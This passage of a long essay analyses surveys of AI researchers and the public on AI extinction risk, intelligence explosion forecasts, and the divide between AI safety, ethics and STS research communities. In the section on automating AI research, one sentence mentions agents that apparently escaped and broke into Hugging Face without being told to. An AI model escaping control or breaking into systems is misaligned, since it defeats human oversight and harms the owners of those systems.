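| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
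| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |

The same number of people worried most about AI progress stalling as about AI disempowering humanity. But existential risk and four related categories in the table (alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment) total 12 percent. The true combined share may be lower, because one answer could count in several categories (the shares in the full list add up to about 137 percent). Some answers about alignment may also concern present systems, such as one about making high-stakes decisions with AI that might not share our interests. So the share whose greatest worry was losing control of advanced AI was probably between 3 and 12 percent.

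Grouping the answers differently also raises the share of other worries. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Only a small minority of AI researchers put a machine takeover first in 2024, however the answers are grouped.

Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also says that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment. This caveat is a better reading of the survey than the answer to the title question, because someone who names misinformation as their greatest worry may also be very concerned about extinction, and the survey question gave them no way to say so.

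The UCL team also asked researchers whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it. Some 51 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Only 5 percent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

O'Donovan's team cites a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The two results are consistent if many researchers expect AGI eventually, but by some other method.

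O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their data alone can't support this conclusion, because they measured what worries researchers most, and a danger can deserve a government's attention even if nobody ranks it as their top worry.

### Probabilities of extinction

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for probabilities instead. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those they contacted. They used three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw at most one:

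| Supposed cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

Researchers asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI gave it a mean probability three percentage points higher than researchers asked about one caused by AI advances in general. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. Losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than the general case. No one contradicted themselves, because each researcher saw only one version of the question, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the catastrophe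 easier to believe in.

In another question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9 percent to extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction". This category is broader than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents were assuming very capable AI, so one would expect a higher figure than in the table.

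Grace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention a much worse case, a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was worded. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the 5 percent figure still should not be read as a measurement.

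Answers also vary widely with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event whose organisers adapted the question about AI advances for their audience. The audience's median answer before the talk was about ten times the researchers'.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

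The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism.

Dietterich is right about the assumption, but the three questions that produced the 5 percent figure did not include it. It may still have influenced the answers, because nearly everyone also got the question that contained it. He overstates what an alarmist could do with the results, since answers of zero from most researchers would have embarrassed anyone warning of extinction. His stronger point is that nobody had to give reasons, and that few respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". On that view, the 5 percent reflects an attitude more than a forecast. Katja Grace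 replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

O'Donovan's team agrees with Dietterich and says the framing undermines the value of the findings. But the UCL question's wording also affects the answers, because asking for a single worry favours dangers that come to mind quickly. Respondents in the summer of 2024 had probably read a lot about deepfakes.

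Neither survey provides much information about the people who didn't answer. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors who replied to the pause letter, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She also complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The UCL survey's response rate was 7.6 percent, even counting everyone who only started it. If every researcher who ignored Grace's invitation would have given extinction less than a 5 percent chance, the share giving 5 percent or more would be about 7.5 percent of those invited, not half. That is very unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out.

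### The question about an intelligence explosion

Grace's team also asked about the growth claim. In 2023, 299 respondents read an argument with two steps:

1. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI.
2. In less than five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

The respondents then chose how likely it was that the argument is "broadly correct". The median answer was in the 41–60 percent range, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. Researchers also estimated what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

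| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These figures fit Chalmers's argument better than Good's. Chalmers's argument requires superintelligence to follow within decades, which the median researcher thought somewhat more likely than not. Almost anyone who accepts the halving timetable would consider a 10 percent chance within two years too low.

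The "could" in step 2 makes the argument easy to accept, since a person can agree that a loop could speed progress up tenfold and still think it probably won't. Still, most AI researchers don't dismiss an intelligence explosion when asked about it, and these answers are far from the "overall skepticism" that Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009.

Opinions about dates changed much more. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but a year later they gave the same odds for 2047. ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, seems to have persuaded many of them that the first such machine would arrive sooner, without changing what they expected it to do next. Data from AI companies on how much AI speeds up AI research came later, so the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

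The dates also depend heavily on wording. Some respondents were asked when machines could do all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*. These are nearly the same achievement, but the group asked about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116, almost 70 years later than the group asked about tasks.

### How one person can give both answers

A researcher might think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity and a 95 percent chance that AI-made falsehoods will badly damage elections within a few years. Without changing their mind, this researcher would be in the half of Grace's respondents who gave extinction a chance of 5 percent or more, and in the 8.8 percent of O'Donovan's who worried most about misinformation.

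Many researchers can give extinction at least a 5 percent chance while few name existential risk as their greatest worry. Suppose that, out of 1,000 researchers, 500 do the first and 34 do the second. Even if all 34 are among the 500, the other 466 name something else as their greatest worry.

Grace's survey also shows this pattern. Of the 1,345 people who rated eleven troubling scenarios, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, more than for any other scenario. The two surveys are therefore consistent about what worries AI researchers, but Grace's team also asked a question about probability, which the UCL team did not.

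It is harder to say whether giving both answers is sensible. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and misinformation is unlikely to kill nearly that many, so the imaginary researcher isn't ranking dangers by expected deaths. The researcher may care more about harm that is nearly certain and close at hand, or about problems that somebody knows how to work on. Or "5 percent" may be a polite way to write "very unlikely, but I can't exclude it".

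Many existential-risk researchers would call the first of these a mistake, and many AI ethicists would defend it. If the third explanation is common, Grace's headline figure means much less than it appears to. Researchers could test this by asking the same people for a probability, their greatest worry, and how they would divide a fixed research budget between the two dangers.

### Does the certainty trough fit?

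The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how sure people were about the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the measurements knew the weaknesses of the data and had some doubts. People committed to the missile programme, who used the results but had not produced them, had the fewest doubts, and outsiders and opponents had the most. MacKenzie called this dip in doubt at a middle distance from the technology the certainty trough.

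O'Donovan's team began with this idea and concluded that its survey supports a related one, that "distance lends enchantment", because there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. The support is weak because the survey found a great variety of worries, which doesn't show that individual researchers are uncertain. Fifty researchers could each be quite sure of a different danger. The survey also left out the group that matters most for the trough, committed users such as executives and investors.

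About 87 percent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an official survey. This comparison also fails to support the idea that people are more enthusiastic about a technology the further they are from it. It fits MacKenzie's expectation that outsiders would be the most doubtful.

Staff at the leading AI companies are harder to fit to the trough, because they make the most advanced systems but, in the interviews, took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. But they could take it seriously without being certain of it. A person who gives an explosion a 50 percent chance is as uncertain as possible, while a person who gives it 2 percent is nearly sure that it won't happen. The trough may fit if company staff are near 50 percent and academics near 2, because the makers would then be the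 less certain group, but it doesn't fit if company staff are near 95.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 AI company employees, says that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". It calls rapid acceleration beyond human understanding or control "a real risk". This wording suggests confidence closer to 50% than 95%, but some signatories may be much more confident, since people sign joint statements partly because the wording is cautious.

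It is also unclear who counts as a maker of AI. Most of the UCL respondents worked at universities, where few people train the largest models, so many of them may not have worked on those models. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Respondents at firms were more likely than academics to worry most about hype (7 percent against 4) and to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Simply working at a technology firm therefore does not seem to make people alarmed about extinction.

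The engineers MacKenzie studied had doubts about how well an existing missile would perform. People arguing about an intelligence explosion are guessing what machines nobody has built will be able to do, and experience with today's models may be of limited help. For now, the certainty trough is a good reason to ask confident executives how they know, but it does not explain well why AI companies and universities disagree.

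### What Americans believe, worry about and put first

Public polls are easy to misread because they measure at least three things: whether people believe AI could destroy humanity, whether they worry about it, and whether they want it to take priority over other problems.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Fifty-three percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent that it would become too advanced for humans to control. The public appears far more pessimistic than the researchers, whose median was 5 percent. The comparison is loose because nobody knows what probability people mean by "somewhat likely", but a typical person who meant 5 percent would surely have chosen a different answer. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), a majority also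 believed that superhuman AI will be developed.

More people say they worry about AI threatening human survival than say they expect it to happen, since people can worry about outcomes they don't expect. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found earlier in September that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

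Priorities are the hardest to measure because a respondent can call everything important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In research published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, and they more often chose economic disruption. This fits an earlier poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), in which 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

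Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, gave both kinds of answer. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

Theusch's remark may partly explain why people who expect AI to destroy humanity go on using it, a question SmarterArticles raises. In the October 2025 poll, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person giving up a chatbot would make no difference to the danger, so continued use doesn't prove that the fear is insincere. The policies people support are better evidence of their sincerity. In the Future of Life Institute survey, nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. The second figure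 may overstate support, because the institute campaigns for such a pause and few people would oppose requiring proof of safety. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The UCL team gave researchers the same list of possible harms that British statisticians had shown the public in 2023. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

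### Before and after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation put AI safety on front pages, and a week later Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, was asking whether companies and governments could agree to act. If it also changed the public's mind, the change should appear in answers about the pace of AI, since several pollsters had already asked about that:

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
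|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The February figures are from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the May figures are from YouGov (2026). The numbers show no rise. Excluding those who were unsure, 75 percent of Pew's respondents already said "too quickly" in February, so the September figure could even be a fall, though the questions differed too much to establish one.

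But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports rising concern. Both results can be right, because most people already thought that AI was moving too fast. Someone who thought so in May and became much more frightened in September would give the same answer to that question both times.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans may have grown. At the start of June, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC's figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. In YouGov's September poll, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Trump had meanwhile spoken out against slowing down, and some Republicans may have followed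 him. But the apparent growth could also be due to the two pollsters asking different questions, and only repeating the same question would show whether the gap had grown.

Young people have probably become more doubtful as well. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

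AI researchers' views may be changing too. In Grace's 2023 survey, about 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38 percent said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The word "frontier" limits the question to the most advanced systems, which could explain some of the difference, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large one.

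### Whose forecasts came closest

Forecasts of how fast AI improves are easier to score than forecasts of extinction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

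Some of the forecasts he scored:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
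| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both tests, Todd had expected more than most forecasters did.

The researchers in Grace's survey series made their worst forecasts about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, a newer wave of over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though he had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few to predict it, and Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's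 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score. The misses are also less independent than they look. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters had to guess whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who wrongly guessed that it wouldn't would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and revenue, so many of the misses may come from a single mistake. Forecasters did better on economic output and employment, which matter more to most people. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on either by now, and there hasn't been one, as Narayanan and Kapoor would agree.

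This record makes it harder to dismiss company leaders' predictions as sales talk, at least over a year or two, and it suggests that the researchers' date of 2047 is too late. It does not test the 5 percent estimate for extinction or the even odds on an intelligence explosion, because an expert who expects a machine far too late may still be right about what it will do once it arrives. To test forecasts of growth, someone would have to ask forecasters now how long each of the next few doublings of AI ability will take. Those who believe step 4 of Good's argument should expect each doubling to take less time than the last, and the results could begin to prove them wrong within a few years.

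## Differences in language, publication and evidence between the fields

Scoring forecasts can settle some disputes about AI, but only among people who make forecasts. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes forecasting AI's future abilities as a common feature of AI safety research. Few scholars in science and technology studies (STS) make such forecasts, and many object to putting numbers on these questions. An existential-risk researcher and an STS scholar can therefore talk in good faith and each still believe that the other avoided the question.

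### Probability and plausibility

A forecaster who states a probability can turn out to be wrong by a measurable amount. A common measure, the Brier score, is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it happens, someone who gave it 20 percent scores 0.64 and someone who gave it 2 percent scores 0.96. Lower scores are better. Existential-risk researchers also need probabilities to compare dangers by expected deaths.

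STS scholars more often ask whether a future is plausible. They check whether a story about it makes sense, given what they know about how people, organisations and machines behave. They may find two incompatible futures equally plausible and conclude that people still have a choice between them.

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more plausible even though it becomes less probable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, then adds which company does it, where the electricity comes from, why regulators allow it and how the staff react. Readers can compare this fuller story with what they know about companies and regulators, and may find it more convincing. But if each of the four details has an 80 percent chance of being right, given the rest of the story, the probability of the whole story is only 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or about 12 percent.

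Forecasters rightly distrust vivid stories, because specific details can make an event seem more likely. In Grace's survey, researchers gave a catastrophe a higher probability when the question named a specific cause. STS scholars are also right to distrust bare numbers, since a number without a story leaves them nothing to examine.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides the uncertainty and range of opinion that are normal in science. They cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. A single probability of catastrophe would not show these mixed views. The objection is stronger against quoting one summary figure than against asking for probabilities,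 because a full set of answers can show disagreement quite well, as Grace's survey did.

Even the word "risk" has different meanings in different papers. O'Donovan's team uses it for possible threats to anything people value, including livelihoods and democratic institutions. Benthall expresses it as a product of three quantities. Someone using the first meaning can list the risks of AI without estimating anything, but someone using the second would consider that list only a first step.

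### One sentence and six sets of questions

Take the sentence "AI may automate AI research by 2030". Researchers from different fields would want to know different things about it:

| Who asks | What they would ask | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk researchers | How likely is it, and what would follow? | A dated forecast that someone can check |
| STS scholars | Who is saying this, and to whom? Which jobs does "AI research" leave out? | A close study of work in a laboratory |
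| Technology assessors | What supports the claim, and how uncertain is it? | A report with several options for a parliament |
| Responsible-innovation researchers | Who had a say, and can they still change course? | Public involvement early enough to matter |
| AI ethicists | Who loses work, and who answers for mistakes? | Evidence about identifiable people |
| Policy researchers | Which authority could measure or limit it? | A rule that an agency could enforce |

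A forecaster has to define the terms before giving a probability, as in "By 31 December 2030, at least one company will report that AI completes 95 percent of its research tasks without human help." Anyone can check whether a company has reported this, but the definition takes for granted much of what an STS scholar would want to investigate, such as who decides what counts as a task and when it is complete. If engineers spend their days deciding which of the AI's results to trust, the company might not list that as a research task. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for August 2026 depends on choices like these.

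The same difference may explain part of the gap in Grace's survey between the predicted dates for automating all tasks and the much later dates for automating all occupations. A forecaster would see the gap as an embarrassing effect of wording. An STS scholar might say that an occupation also includes responsibility and the trust of colleagues, which a list of tasks leaves out.

STS methods also have a gap. An excellent study of how one laboratory worked in 2026 may be of little use for predicting 2030, but a minister deciding whether to pay for monitoring needs some idea of how likely the event is.

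The sentence also makes AI the actor. An STS scholar might rewrite it as "Companies may use AI to replace most of their researchers by 2030", which names people who could decide otherwise. This version describes ordinary automation more accurately, but it fits the summer's escapes badly, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds the picture of AI as an independent actor in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. In that picture, the danger comes from the machine itself, however people use it. Both descriptions can be true of the same company, and a good account of automated research would need both.

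"Alignment" has a similar double meaning. When software wrongly refuses people housing, an AI safety researcher is likely to ask how engineers could specify its goal better, while an AI ethicist is more likely to ask who chose the goal and whether the housing office was already refusing the same people.

### A research community outside the journals

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied people who work on AI safety much as STS scholars study a laboratory. They describe these people as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which grew out of effective altruism, concern for the distant future and the study of existential risk. They examined how the group builds a community through web forums and career advice, makes forecasts, writes research papers and runs prize competitions.

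They use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how people join the community. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, debates on the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety research that other members post online. Eventually the student notices that the community is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments.

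Shazeda Ahmed described the AI safety community in more detail in an Overthink podcast episode, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Members post research on forums without peer review, and others build on it very quickly. Philanthropies and technology billionaires fund much of the work. Newcomers enter through fellowships, boot camps and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. The community also has its own think tanks and polling organisations. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", and many seemed to want a place to discuss these ideas without stigma. That fits with what the doctoral student told Field's team about being taken for a crackpot.

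These arrangements do much of what journals do in other fields. Forum comments take the place of referees' reports, and employers can treat a fellowship as a sign that a young researcher is considered promising. Prize competitions reward criticism, which journals rarely pay for. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI at 15 percent, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 7 or 35 percent. The fund collapsed later that year, along with Bankman-Fried's company.

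Open Philanthropy launched a similar contest in March 2023 and received 135 entries. It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters were sceptical about extinction. Funders deserve some credit for paying people to challenge their views, but they also decide whether the challenge has succeeded. An STS scholar who thought such probability estimates meaningless would have had little to submit to a contest about changing them.

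Much of the funding comes from a few sources. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the community more credible. A researcher who doubts the funder's basic outlook has few other places to apply for funding.

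Ahmed complains that nobody asks the community's leading figures "what we stand to lose if they're wrong". The question is fair, since being wrong would waste money and careers and might lead to bad laws. People who advise governments to ignore the danger should have to answer it too. Ahmed also wondered what people who expected AGI within three to five years would say when that time was up. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so those people have less to explain than Ahmed implied.

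The study describes how the community holds together and doesn't test whether its claims are true. Every academic field has funders, favourite books and jargon, and without a comparison it is hard to tell how unusual this community is. Ahmed partly accepts this. When people ask whether the community is distorting institutions such as think tanks and universities, she answers that it uses them the way other groups always have.

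### Why its members bypass journals

The most common reason is that publishing takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in advanced AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, said that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel they have no time to spend on writing.

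Members also had little reason to expect academics to welcome them. According to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, most academics until recently regarded the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Peer review in computer science is poor anyway, because reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some of them use ChatGPT to do the reviewing.

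In 2023 Krueger urged AI safety researchers to write for academics. He reported that researchers outside universities usually gave one of three reasons for not doing so: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

The replies to Krueger's *Publish or perish* include better reasons for using forums instead of journals. A former neuroscientist wrote that waiting for referees slows the exchange of ideas terribly, and that forum comments make experts' discussions public. Another commenter, who had read neuroscience papers closely, was told by an author that he might be the first to do so apart from close collaborators and the referees. But someone who writes for both forums and journals warned that referees would have "quickly demolished" some forum work for unknowingly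 repeating earlier research.

The first of Krueger's three reasons is the worst, because the person most likely to find a mistake may be someone the author has never thought of talking to. Language-processing researchers already complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, keep rediscovering old methods. There is also a circular problem in that researchers who expect AGI very soon skip the journals, which leaves fewer outsiders to read and correct their reasons for expecting it.

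Peer review would only partly help, because referees tend to come from the author's own field. Bareis and colleagues found that indexed papers neglected chips and institutions despite peer review. An economist or an anthropologist would have been more likely to notice the omission.

Two recent proposals would make AI safety research easier to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers share their materials publicly and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This would let outsiders challenge a claim without first earning the community's trust. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel announced a journal that would pay its reviewers and credit them publicly. For each accepted paper, the reviewers would publish a guide describing the paper's intended audience and weaknesses.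 The editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

MacKinlay and Riedel wanted to reach academics as well as forum members, but a reader told them that the announcement seemed to address only the forum, and listed phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". The editors had not noticed that their wording was particular to their community. They replied that "it's just how we tend to talk" and promised more conventional wording.

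### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on one or both subjects. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers.

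The study found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp. The share was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the camps lowers each camp's figure but counts only once in the overall one. For every collaboration across the camps, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83 percent, were within one camp. Since the camps are of similar size, choosing partners at random would have given roughly 50 percent.

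That arithmetic works only if there are two kinds of author, but Roytburg and Miller used three. They classed 1,233 authors as purely safety, 1,003 as purely ethics, and 2,328, or 51 percent, as mixed. So the 83.1 percent must either leave out the mixed authors or count each of them towards one camp. Although a single stray keyword could get an author classed as mixed, "schism", Roytburg and Miller's word, is too strong if half of the regular authors have touched on both subjects.

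They also conclude that a few people connect the two camps, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so nearly all of the effect comes from some people having many more co-authors than others. A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five collaborations connected only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

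The study doesn't compare these camps with other specialities, such as computer vision and language processing, whose members may also write mostly with one another. It leaves out journals and forums, so it includes little writing by philosophers, STS scholars or the community in Ahmed's study. It is good evidence that computing researchers in the two camps seldom work together, but weak evidence about the people who disagree over extinction.

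### What AI safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked what AI safety researchers study. They searched two academic indexes for papers on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and followed citations from eleven influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383. The search ended on 1 November 2023.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included work on machines that modify themselves and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like work on aircraft. They worry that identifying the field with extinction risk will put off researchers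 who don't share that concern, and make people who doubt the risk resist safety measures in general.

Their search partly determined this result. Searching for "robust" brings in many engineers who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers, and the review left out the forums where Ahmed's team found the community it described. The two teams used the same name for two overlapping groups, and each described its own group reasonably well.

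In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simplest definition of AI safety, which covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under this definition, an audit of biased hiring software would count as AI safety. They argue that the definition conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their own work.

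A larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety, many of them from the websites of laboratories and institutes. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories.

The ethics and safety papers both dealt with opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though often for different reasons. Ethicists want explanations of a system so that people can hold someone to account after it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Other subjects hardly overlapped. Almost all the work on self-improving AI was in the safety papers, which rarely used methods that involve affected people in the research, even though an intelligence explosion would affect everyone.

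The language of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have changed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be contributing by making everybody's prose sound the same.

### Miles Brundage's review of *Superintelligence*

At least one responsible-innovation researcher, Miles Brundage, took up the subject long before anyone made these counts. In 2015 he was at Arizona State University, working on a grant from the National Science Foundation's Virtual Institute for Responsible Innovation. He had also written a chapter on AI and responsible innovation for a book edited by Vincent Müller, who later argued against the case for existential risk. Katja Grace and Seth Baum, who studied the danger, commented on drafts of his review of Bostrom's book.

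Brundage wrote that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. When newspaper critics pointed out how limited AI was at the time, Brundage answered that this missed the point, because even if highly intelligent systems were decades away, keeping them safe could be hard enough to justify serious research now.

He did not think Bostrom had proved that an explosion would happen. He reported the doubts of Hanson, Grace and Bengio, and argued that settling the matter would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far anyone can improve it. AI researchers had not agreed on one. He thought an explosion was worth researching but hesitated to agree with Bostrom that this was the essential task of the age.

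His main criticisms concern the last chapters, where Bostrom turns from machines to society:

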